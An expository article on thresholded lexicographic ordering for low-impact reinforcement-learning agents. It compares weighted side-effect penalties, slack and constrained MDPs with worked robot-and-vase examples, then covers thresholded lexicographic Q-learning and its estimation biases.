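# Thresholded lexicographic ordering for low-impact reinforcement-learning agents

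## Side effects and rewards with more than one part

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) is a rule for choosing between options that score on more than one objective. It compares the options on the first objective, ignoring gains above a fixed threshold, and uses the next objective to break ties. AI safety researchers have applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. They want a low-impact agent, which does its job without needlessly changing its surroundings. It has a task objective, which rewards it for doing the job, and a side-effect objective, a reward that falls when it changes its surroundings. When the researchers apply TLO, they put the side-effect objective first.

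Even a very simple task can need two objectives. Suppose a household robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used this example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to introduce what they called negative side effects. Suppose also that the designer awards 50 points for delivering the box and takes off 1 point for every step. The straight path takes 6 steps and knocks over the vase, for a total of 44. A detour takes 8 steps and leaves the vase standing, for a total of 42. A robot that maximises the total will take the straight path. Because the total doesn't count breakage, the robot would break any number of things to save a single step.

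The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase. Subtracting 5 points brings the straight path down to 39, so the detour scores higher. But the robot could also scrape the walls or short out a power socket, and each of these needs its own penalty. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could find and penalise every possible disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for safety problems, likewise argues that writing out all the constraints is laborious and produces a brittle list. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Designers can usually anticipate what belongs in the task part because they build a robot for a purpose. The environment part is harder to specify because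 it has to cover everything that should stay as it is.

A low-impact agent replaces the long list with a general preference for leaving things alone. The robot should still deliver the box, but in a way that disturbs little else. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, suggests why this might be easier than listing harms. Which changes count as bad depends on human values in all their detail, whereas "few side effects" might have a simple core that a designer could specify or an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. According to the entry, nobody has yet stated that core compactly. The approach also depends on the empirical assumption that an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

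### States, actions and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a state describes the situation at a given moment, which here means the positions of the robot, box and vase. In each state the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

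A policy is the agent's rule for acting. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. The value of a policy is its expected return, meaning the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. With a single reward, an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Q-learning is a standard way of finding such a policy without a model of how the environment works. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$: the return it can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, having received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, it adjusts the estimate:

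$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. If the old estimate is 20, the agent loses 1 point for the step, the best estimate in the next state is 30 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the new evidence is $-1 + 0.9 \times 30 = 26$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate moves to 23. Over many episodes, the reward for delivery raises the estimates along the path, from the end back to the start. During training the agent takes some random actions to explore; afterwards it takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. Both the update and the final choice require finding the highest estimate, which is easy as long as each estimate is one number.

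### Several rewards at once

The multi-objective version keeps the rewards apart. A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) has the same ingredients as the single-objective model: states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. The difference is that each step returns a vector of rewards, with one entry per objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the value of a policy $\pi$ accordingly, as a vector of expected discounted returns:

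$$V^{\pi}_i = E_{\pi}\left[\, r_{i,1} + \gamma\, r_{i,2} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,3} + \dots \,\right]$$

Here $V^{\pi}_i$ is the vector's entry for objective $i$, $r_{i,1}$ is the reward on that objective for the first step, $r_{i,2}$ is the reward for the second, and so on. The expectation $E_{\pi}$ averages over the starting state and any randomness while the agent follows $\pi$.

Vectors, unlike numbers, cannot always be ranked from worst to best. The value of each of the robot's policies, ignoring discounting, is a pair with the side-effect objective first and a score of −1 for a broken vase. The straight path has value (−1, 44) and the 8-step detour has value (0, 42), so each is better than the other on one objective. A 10-step detour has value (0, 40), and the designer can reject it because the 8-step detour does as well on side effects and better on the task. One policy Pareto-dominates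 another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Here it contains the straight path and the 8-step detour, and choosing between them requires more information about what the owner cares about.

Keeping the entries separate also makes the agent's behaviour easier to examine. Hayes and colleagues imagine someone asking why a robot destroyed a vase. If the robot was trained on one combined reward, the questioner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. Separate estimates might show that swerving would have cut the chance of hitting the vase almost to zero but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. The questioner could then object that the dog estimate looks wrong, or that saving the vase justifies a slightly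 higher chance of mildly inconveniencing the dog.

### The weighted penalty

Most work on low-impact agents has nevertheless combined the two objectives into one number. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b)$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down. The function $d$ measures how far the current state $s_t$ is from a baseline $b$, the reference state for judging impact. The weight $\lambda$, which is zero or more, is the number of points of task reward subtracted for each unit of impact. The result is an ordinary reward, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists compatibility with standard single-reward algorithms among the main attractions of weighted sums. The method works in the vase example. If a broken vase is one unit of impact, the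 robot takes the detour for any $\lambda$ above 2.

A good $\lambda$ is harder to find when almost anything the agent does changes its environment. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such environments, all but small values of $\lambda$ make the agent do nothing, while small values may allow real damage. Designers tend to choose the weight by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues call this tuning semi-blind because doubling the weight on an objective need not double the result on it.

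Tuning could in principle just take time, but there is a second difficulty that more time does not solve. Suppose the same robot spends an hour moving boxes through a cluttered room and has three deterministic policies available. The task objective counts boxes delivered, and the side-effect objective subtracts a point for each object knocked over.

| Policy | Side-effect objective | Task objective | Weighted score | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ |
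|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −10 | 10 | $10 - 10\lambda$ | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Careful | −5 | 4 | $4 - 5\lambda$ | 1.5 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front. An owner who is happy to pick up five objects, but not more, would want Careful. But no weight $\lambda$ makes it the best policy, because Careful beats Fast only if $\lambda$ is above 1.2 and beats Idle only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8. As the designer raises $\lambda$, the best policy changes directly from Fast to Idle at $\lambda = 1$.

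No weight makes Careful the best-scoring policy, because of the shape of the front. On a plot with one objective on each axis, Careful lies below the straight line from Fast to Idle, in what the literature calls a concave region. The line's midpoint, (−5, 5), is better than Careful's (−5, 4). For any weight, the midpoint's score is the average of Fast's and Idle's scores, so at least one of those policies scores at least as high as the midpoint and therefore higher than Careful. If Careful had delivered seven boxes, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.6 and 1.4 would select it.

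One reply is that the robot could toss a coin each morning to choose between Fast and Idle. On average it would then deliver five boxes and knock over five objects, which beats Careful outright. The reply is mathematically sound. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when stochastic policies are allowed, but can miss some when policies must be deterministic. Even with stochastic policies, the weight gives poor control, because Fast, Idle and every mixture of them tie at $\lambda = 1$, so setting the weight does not by itself produce the even mixture.

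Flipping the coin is also a poor solution for this owner, who would come home to ten objects on the floor on half of all days. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice of drug. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) similarly considers only deterministic policies because they may be the only acceptable kind in some applications.

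The gap also appears in experiments. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine loses 1 point per step and finds more valuable treasure the farther it goes. The Pareto front is concave and contains ten optimal trade-offs. They trained Q-learning agents with eleven weightings of the two objectives, for 400,000 steps each, and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum found two of the ten trade-offs, the ones at the extreme ends. Pareto Q-learning, a method that keeps whole sets of non-dominated value vectors, found nine.

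That result depends on an environment with a concave front. In a second test, a four-room grid with three objectives, the weighted sum found more trade-offs than the non-linear scoring rule Shah and Jeewa compared it with. Weighting can fail on a concave front, so the case against it depends on the front's shape, which a designer will often not know in a new environment.

### Where the multi-objective approach came from

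In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had already suggested other approaches besides penalizing side effects. They proposed giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which is closer to a threshold than to a weight. They also proposed learning the side-effect component separately from the task component, on the grounds that side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different tasks, but neither should knock over the furniture. They did not frame the problem as multi-objective reinforcement learning.

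The other strand came from Peter Vamplew, a multi-objective reinforcement learning researcher, and his colleagues. In 2018 they argued that designing an agent to maximise a single expected utility is risky, because anything missing from the utility function goes unprotected. They proposed that designers add explicit alignment objectives alongside the main one. Their framework, called multiobjective maximum expected utility, left open which alignment objective to use and how to trade it off against the task.

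In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) took impact as the alignment objective and derived a reward for it directly from observations of the environment's state. They tried several action-selection rules based on lexicographic ordering instead of a weighted sum. They described the paper as the first to treat impact minimisation from an explicitly multi-objective perspective.

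Lindner and colleagues point to 2020 work by Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein, which had already formulated side effects as a multi-objective Markov decision process. Their agent learns a separate penalty for side effects and reduces it while staying close to the best achievable performance on the task. It puts the task first and avoids side effects only as far as a small permitted loss on the task allows, whereas a low-impact agent that uses TLO puts avoiding side effects first.

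## The ordering rule and what its threshold does

Without a threshold, lexicographic ordering ranks options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way. "Azure" comes before "bad" because of its first letter, regardless of the letters that follow.

The three policies for the robot in the cluttered room are Fast (−10, 10), Careful (−5, 4) and Idle (0, 0), with the side-effect value written first. Plain ordering selects Idle, because only Idle leaves every object standing. It would still select Idle if Careful knocked over a single object and delivered a thousand boxes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes such an ordering as preferring an infinitesimal gain on the first objective to a large gain on the second. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein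 and Mouaddib, 2015) objects that this can be too rigid, because it rules out accepting a minimal risk in return for a large saving. Under plain ordering, a robot that can hardly move without disturbing something would do very little work.

### Clipping the side-effect value

TLO loosens the ordering by ignoring improvements beyond the threshold. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, define it for two objectives. Call an option's side-effect value $U_1$, its task value $U_2$ and the threshold $T$. The clipped value $\min(U_1, T)$ equals $U_1$ up to the threshold and stays at $T$ beyond it. Option $U$ ranks above option $U'$ if one of three conditions holds:

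$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{(1)}\quad \min(U_1,T) > \min(U_1',T)\\
&\text{(2)}\quad \min(U_1,T) = \min(U_1',T)\ \text{ and }\ U_2 > U_2'\\
&\text{(3)}\quad \min(U_1,T) = \min(U_1',T),\ \ U_2 = U_2'\ \text{ and }\ U_1 > U_1'
\end{aligned}$$

With a threshold of −5, the clipped values are −10 for Fast, −5 for Careful and −5 for Idle. This eliminates Fast and leaves Careful and Idle tied. Careful wins the tie because it delivers four boxes and Idle delivers none. No weighted sum of the two objectives could select Careful. The options here are whole policies, but Q-learning applies the rule to single actions.

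Condition (3) matters when the robot could avoid damage without doing worse on the task. Suppose two routes each deliver four boxes, but one knocks over five objects and the other none. Both meet the threshold and they tie on the task, so only the unclipped side-effect value separates them. Vamplew and colleagues include this condition to ensure that the selected policy is Pareto-optimal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, extend TLO to any number of objectives, with a threshold for each one except the last, but omit this condition. Their definition ranks the two routes equally, so a robot following it could take either one.

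Vamplew and colleagues illustrate the rule with six policies whose values on both objectives lie between 0 and 1. Plain ordering selects the sixth policy, which has the highest value on the first objective but a very poor one on the second. With a threshold of 0.6 on the first objective, clipping doesn't change the first three policies' values, which are below the threshold, but it sets the other three policies' values on that objective to 0.6. The rule then selects the fourth policy because it has the highest value of those three on the second objective. No weighted sum can select the fourth policy, just as none can select Careful.

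With two objectives, TLO can reach every deterministic policy on the Pareto front. To select a particular one, the designer sets $T$ equal to that policy's side-effect value. Any other policy that met this threshold and did better on the task would dominate the chosen one, but by definition no policy on the front is dominated. In Deep Sea Treasure, a threshold of −16 on the time objective selects a 14-step trip to a treasure worth 50.

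Tercan and Prabhu consider TLO easier to use than weights because the designer can state each limit in the objective's own units. The robot's owner can set a limit of five knocked-over objects without deciding how many boxes an object is worth. However, *LPPG-RL* (2025), which proposes its own lexicographic learning method, argues that some learning algorithms, including Tercan and Prabhu's, need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. This is less of a problem when the unit is a knocked-over object than when it is a point on an abstract impact measure.

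### When all, some or none of the options reach the threshold

The table shows the clipped side-effect values of the robot's three policies at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Fast | Careful | Idle | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | Fast |
| −5 | −10 | −5 | −5 | Careful |
| −3 | −10 | −5 | −3 | Idle |

When the threshold is −12, every policy meets it, so TLO ranks policies by task value and uses side effects only to break ties. A very low threshold therefore turns TLO into plain lexicographic ordering with the task first.

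With the threshold at −5 or −3, some policies meet it and others don't. Any policy that meets it ranks above any that doesn't, however many boxes the other delivers, and task value determines the order among those that meet it. In the economist Herbert Simon's term, the agent satisfices on side effects, meaning that it accepts whatever is good enough instead of looking for the best. It still maximises task value, so it will use up its whole side-effect allowance for a small gain. With the threshold at −5, a policy with value (−5, 5) ranks above one with value (0, 4), so the robot knocks over five objects to deliver one more box.

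When no policy reaches the threshold, however, TLO reduces to plain lexicographic ordering and is just as rigid. Suppose a room is so crowded that the robot has to choose between (−7, 0) and (−8, 9). With a threshold of −5, clipping changes neither side-effect value, so TLO selects the first policy and gives up nine boxes to save one object. Task performance would matter only if the two policies tied exactly on side effects. If the designer had set the threshold at −8, both policies would have met it and the robot would have delivered all nine boxes.

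Falling back on the least harmful option makes more sense when the differences below the threshold are serious. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, uses the same fallback in a simulated world where an agent can bring water to people who ask for it or work on a task of its own. A learned measure scores each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable its consequences are to other people. The agent may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. It then chooses among the permitted actions based on its own reward. If someone's request is about to expire and the only water is poisoned, handing over the water scores 0 and missing the deadline scores 0.2. Both scores are below the threshold, so the agent takes the higher-scoring option and misses the deadline instead of poisoning someone.

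### Turning the ranking into a single number

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that plain lexicographic preferences have no real-valued utility function, meaning no function gives every option a single number so that better options always have higher numbers. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) proves the same result for a wider class of orderings.

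Suppose side-effect values can lie anywhere on a continuous scale and, for contradiction, that a utility function $u$ exists. For every side-effect value $r$, the option $(r, 1)$ is better than $(r, 0)$, so there is a gap between $u(r,0)$ and $u(r,1)$. Both options at any higher side-effect value are better than both options at $r$, so their gap lies entirely above the gap at $r$. No two gaps overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But fractions can form a numbered list and the points on a continuous scale cannot, so there are too few fractions for all the gaps.

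This argument depends on the continuous scale. If side effects are counted in whole objects knocked over and the robot delivers at most ten boxes, the designer can multiply the side-effect value by 11 and add the number of boxes. One object then outweighs any possible difference in boxes, so the total reproduces the plain ordering exactly.

As Vamplew and colleagues note, TLO can take the form of a discontinuous function of the two values, given assumptions about the ranges of those values. For example, if the task value never falls below 0, the following function captures the main part of the rule:

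$$F(U_1,U_2)=\begin{cases}U_2 & \text{if } U_1 \ge T\\ U_1 - T & \text{if } U_1 < T\end{cases}$$

An option that meets the threshold scores its task value, which is 0 or more. Any other option gets a negative score equal to the amount by which it falls short. At a threshold of −5, Careful scores 4, Idle 0 and Fast −5. The score jumps at the threshold. For example, a policy that delivers four boxes scores 4 if its side-effect value is −5, but −0.01 if that value is −5.01.

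$F$ omits some of the tie-breaks. It gives two policies with side-effect value −7 the same score, whereas TLO prefers the one with the higher task value. On a continuous scale, no function can include all the tie-breaks, because clipping has no effect below the threshold. TLO is plain lexicographic ordering there, so Debreu's argument applies again. If both values are whole numbers within known limits, the designer can encode the tie-breaks by adding fractions smaller than 1. A program can also apply TLO without such a function, by comparing two pairs of values directly.

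Balogh proves a related result about a single choice between permitted and forbidden actions. Adjusting the actions' task values guarantees that a permitted action ranks first if and only if every adjusted value a forbidden action could have is below every adjusted value the best permitted action could have. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the forbidden actions' values fails when task values have no upper limit. In the water world, serving a request earns 3 points, so a penalty of 10 fails once the forbidden action earns more than 13 points, and a penalty of 1,000 fails once it earns more than 1,003. If all task values lie between $-M$ and $M$, a penalty works exactly when it is larger than $2M$, the full width of the range.

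If task values are unbounded, the designer can rule out the forbidden actions, which amounts to giving them a value of minus infinity. Balogh shows that this is the only solution if the values of permitted actions must stay unchanged. Otherwise, the designer can use an S-shaped function to compress every task value into the range between 0 and 1, then add 1 for permitted actions. These keep their order and always score above the forbidden ones. This is consistent with Debreu's result that a single number cannot represent the ordering over a continuous range of side-effect values, because here it only has to separate two groups of actions.

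In the cluttered room, where the robot delivers between 0 and 10 boxes, a flat penalty of more than 10 points for missing the threshold would always enforce it. The weight $\lambda$ instead penalizes every object separately. With the threshold at −5, any flat penalty above 6 points selects Careful, which no value of $\lambda$ can do.

TLO and plain ordering also differ in how they rank gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, they amount to maximising the average of a single utility. One axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms amount to comparing average vectors lexicographically. They add a "Safety First" axiom,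 under which any chance of a certain terrible outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Continuity then fails, because if C is the terrible outcome and B is safe, a gamble with a 99.99% chance of A and a 0.01% chance of C is still worse than B.

When TLO ranks average outcomes, it also violates independence, one of the axioms that Hausner kept. Independence requires that if Careful is better than Idle, it stays better when the robot mixes each with the same third policy. With the threshold at −5, TLO prefers Careful to Idle. Suppose a coin toss replaces each with Fast half the time. The mixture of Careful and Fast then averages (−7.5, 7) and misses the threshold, while the mixture of Idle and Fast averages (−5, 5) and meets it, so the preference reverses. The threshold causes this reversal, since plain lexicographic ordering never produces one.

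### Slack and constraints

Wray and colleagues loosened the plain ordering differently, by allowing slack, which is a permitted loss from the best attainable value. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller who has to arrive within 30 minutes has a threshold, while one who is willing to take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible time has slack.

Let $V_1^*$ be the best attainable side-effect value. A slack of $\delta$ admits every policy whose side-effect value is at least $V_1^* - \delta$, and the agent chooses among them by task value. In the cluttered room, $V_1^*$ is 0, so a slack of 5 has the same effect as a threshold of −5. In the crowded room, $V_1^*$ is −7, so a slack of 5 admits policies down to −12, and the robot delivers its nine boxes. Slack always leaves at least one policy to choose from, but it allows more damage in a room where some damage is unavoidable.

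Dividing the slack between individual actions is difficult. The planning algorithm of Wray and colleagues lets each action lose at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$. With a slack of $\delta = 5$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.5 per action. The losses then add up to at most $0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + \dots = 5$, the full slack. But knocking over one avoidable object loses 1 point in a single action, so the algorithm forbids it even if the robot would do no other damage all day. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein warn in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that such local limits exclude too many actions, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one within the overall slack.

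A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is closer to TLO. It maximises one objective subject to fixed limits on the expected values of the others. With two objectives, TLO, slack and a constrained MDP all maximise the task value and differ only in the limit they set on the side-effect value.

| Formulation | Lowest side-effect value allowed | If no policy reaches $T$ |
|---|---|---|
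| Constrained MDP | $T$ | No solution |
| TLO | The lower of $T$ and $V_1^*$ | Least-impact policy |
| Slack | $V_1^* - \delta$ | Unaffected, since slack does not use $T$ |

The table also gives a two-step way to find the best policy under TLO. The first step finds $V_1^*$, ignoring the task, and the second solves a constrained MDP whose limit is the lower of $T$ and $V_1^*$.

For more objectives, Tercan and Prabhu reduce the problem to a series of constrained MDPs. They test whether any policy meets the most important threshold, then whether any policy meets the first two together, and so on. If one policy can meet every threshold, their order doesn't matter and a single constrained MDP is enough. Otherwise, the series determines how many thresholds the agent can meet together, counting down from the most important, and the agent gets as close as it can to the next one. With $K$ objectives,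 this takes at most about $K$ constrained MDPs.

The reduction for slack, which Miura and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, also handles one objective at a time. It finds the best value for the first objective, relaxes that value by the slack, and makes the result a constraint before moving on to the next objective.

*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) draws a constrained MDP as a fan, with each constraint attached directly to the main objective, and a lexicographic problem as a chain, with each objective ranked above the next. If a robot cannot protect both the vase and the power socket, only the chain determines which one it should protect.

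A limit on average values can also make random behaviour optimal. Miura and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The first has a cost of 0 on the main objective and 1 on the other, and the second has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3 on the main objective, the best policy takes the second route 30% of the time, for an average cost of 0.7 on the other objective. A deterministic policy can only take the first route, so its cost on that objective is 1.

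In the cluttered room, the coin toss between Fast and Idle meets a threshold of −5 on average and beats Careful, so a threshold on averages still allows days with ten objects on the floor. The designer could allow only deterministic policies, but Miura and colleagues note that finding the best deterministic policy under slack is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Putting the task first

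*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the opposite order. The agent optimises the task first, then minimises side effects without letting task performance fall by more than a set slack. In the paper's main example, a robot has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible, but dirties a rug because its designers left the rug out of its model of the room.

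The ordering puts the task first because it is meant for settings where the user cares most about the job. If keeping the rug clean makes the delivery take ten times as long, the user may prefer some dirt. The ordering is also meant to guarantee task performance, which weighted sums may not do, and it avoids converting minutes of delay into the cost of cleaning a rug.

The paper's algorithm calculates the minimum slack the agent needs to avoid side effects entirely. It finds the best task value, disables every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best task value again. The difference between the two values is the minimum slack. In the earlier vase example, the robot scores 2 points less if it spares the vase, so it needs a slack of 2. If the agent cannot complete the task without a side effect, no finite slack is enough, and the user has to choose the slack.

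With too little slack, the agent has little room to reduce side effects, and with too much, it may fail to do the job at all. The agent will also use all of its slack even for a small reduction in side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which a slack of 25% of the best task value leaves a side-effect penalty of three units, and a slack of 50% removes it. Given the larger slack, the agent uses all of it to remove the penalty, even if the user would consider that a bad trade. A TLO agent makes the opposite trade when it knocks over five objects to deliver one more box.

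Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the approach in two simulated tasks: pushing a box past surfaces it could damage, and driving past puddles without splashing pedestrians. They varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum. Side-effect penalties tended to fall as the slack increased, while performance on the task changed little. A weighted penalty did poorly with a model of side effects learned from feedback. With a perfect model it did much better, and sometimes about as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance, so errors in the learned model caused at least part of the poor results.

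The two orders can lead to the same choice. In the cluttered room, a task-first robot with a slack of six boxes has to deliver at least four. Only Fast and Careful do that, and the robot picks Careful because it does less damage. TLO with a threshold of −5 also picks Careful. If the room fills up so that Fast knocks over twenty objects and Careful nine, the task-first robot still picks Careful, but the TLO robot stays idle.

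An attainable threshold on side effects limits the damage, as far as the side-effect objective measures it, but doesn't guarantee that the robot will deliver anything. Putting the task first guarantees a minimum level of task performance but doesn't limit the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues apply their method only to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as dirt on a rug. A short circuit that could start a fire is outside that scope, and a task-first robot would cause one whenever every way of avoiding it reduced task performance by more than the slack allowed.

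## Learning with the rule, and why the past matters

TLO ranks policies by their values, but a learning agent does not initially know those values and cannot try every policy. Even ten states with four actions each allow more than a million deterministic policies. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) instead applies the rule to single actions, using estimates that the agent improves with experience.

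### Filtering the actions

For each action in each state, an ordinary Q-learning agent keeps one estimate, while a TLQ agent keeps one per objective. Suppose the threshold is −5 and the robot is standing in a doorway. For each action, it has one estimate of the side-effect value and another of the number of boxes it will deliver from now on.

| Action | Side-effect estimate | Clipped at −5 | Task estimate |
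|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | −8 | −8 | 9 |
| Squeeze past | −4 | −5 | 6 |
| Walk round | −1 | −5 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The agent clips the side-effect estimates and keeps the actions with the highest clipped value, which rules out pushing through. It then compares the task estimates of the other three actions and chooses to squeeze past. With more objectives, it would filter the remaining actions by each objective in order of priority and use the last one to make the final choice.

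The filter has to check every available action, so, as *LPPG-RL* points out, it only works with a discrete set of actions. It wouldn't work for a robot arm that can push with any amount of force.

After acting, the agent updates its estimates. Tercan and Prabhu explain why it cannot simply run a separate copy of Q-learning for each objective. If an action leads to the doorway, a separate copy for the task would credit that action with the nine boxes from pushing through, even though the agent will never push through. The update for each objective therefore considers only the next actions that the more important objectives allow, so the value used for the doorway is six boxes.

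### Clipping the estimates or only the choice

*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) proposed the original method. Its example is a hungry ass standing between two plates of food. If the ass goes to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. The ass must eat a critical amount to stay alive, so the first objective is food, with that amount as its threshold. The second objective is to lose as few plates as possible.

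Their method clips the estimates themselves:

$$\hat Q_i(s,a) = \min\Big(T_i,\; r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s'\mid s,a) \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} \hat Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the threshold for objective $i$, and $\Pr(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The set $A_{i-1}(s')$ contains the actions that the more important objectives allow in $s'$. For the first objective, it contains every action.

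Gábor and colleagues acknowledged that this recursion gives only a lower bound on the value they wanted and may miss optimal solutions. Suppose the ass needs 5 units of food and an action yields either 10 units or none, with equal probability. The average of 5 is enough. But the recursion clips the 10 to 5 before averaging, so the estimate is 2.5 and the action appears to fall short of the threshold.

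Their derivation also assumed that rewards on the first objective are never negative, which is true of food but not of side-effect penalties. Suppose the robot has a threshold of −5, no discounting, and a long walk ahead that damages nothing. The true side-effect value of the walk is 0, but the agent clips it to −5. An earlier action that knocks over one object then gets an estimate of −1 − 5 = −6, which misses the threshold. The clipped estimates therefore allow the robot to knock over almost no objects, although the owner meant to allow five.

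Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stopped clipping the estimates. They trained a simulated car to drive on multilane roads and through intersections, using a neural network to produce the Q-values. Their update is

$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s'\mid s,a) \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')$$

They argued that clipping served only to treat all good-enough actions as equal, which the agent can do when it chooses an action. Clipping the stored estimates makes them too low, for the reason shown in the ass example. Training adds to this bias because the agent learns from one sampled next state at a time and clips each sample separately. If an action loses no objects half the time and eight the other half, its average of −4 meets a threshold of −5. The clipped samples are −5 and −8, which average −6.5, below the threshold.

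Errors in the neural network can add to the bias from clipping. For a safety objective with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, Li and Czarnecki calculated that the network's error must stay below $(1 - 1/\gamma)\,T$ to avoid this extra bias. With a threshold $T$ of −0.5 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the limit is only about 0.005.

Because the learned values were inaccurate in practice, they also dropped the fixed threshold. In each state, their agent keeps the actions whose estimated values are within a set slack of the best estimate. They adapted this slack from Wray and colleagues, who introduced it for planning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same kind of filter, with zero slack for the last objective.

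The unclipped update also has a weakness when combined with a fixed threshold. It estimates the first objective as if the agent will do as little damage as possible from the next step onwards. Suppose the robot passes ten shelves and can save time at each one by knocking over an object. At every shelf, the estimate for the shortcut is −1, well within a threshold of −5. The robot therefore takes all ten shortcuts, and with a hundred shelves it would knock over a hundred objects. Li and Czarnecki warn that policies chosen with fixed local thresholds "can be arbitrarily bad", even if another policy would meet the threshold from every state. They consider such thresholds suitable only for problems that tolerate small local imperfections.

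Vamplew and colleagues' agent updates its estimates using those of the action it would actually choose next. This works in the ten-shelf example. The robot learns that it will take the last five shortcuts, so any earlier one would bring the total to six. It therefore walks round the first five shelves and knocks over exactly five objects. But this update still counts only future impact, so it can fail when the agent has already used part of its allowance.

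### A threshold for the whole episode

Suppose the robot has one decision left in the afternoon. The quick way to finish knocks over five objects and delivers six boxes, while the careful way knocks over one object and delivers three boxes. The threshold for the whole day is −5. If the robot knocked nothing over in the morning, it should choose the quick way. If it unavoidably knocked over four objects in the morning, the quick way would bring the total to nine, so the robot should choose the careful way.

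Suppose an agent has used some of its allowance by knocking over objects in one case but not in another. Someone has since picked up the fallen objects, so the room looks the same in both cases. An agent that chooses based only on the current state has to do the same thing in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. A decision problem is Markovian if the current state contains everything relevant to the choice. A threshold on a whole episode makes the problem non-Markovian, because the remaining allowance depends on how much the agent has already used.

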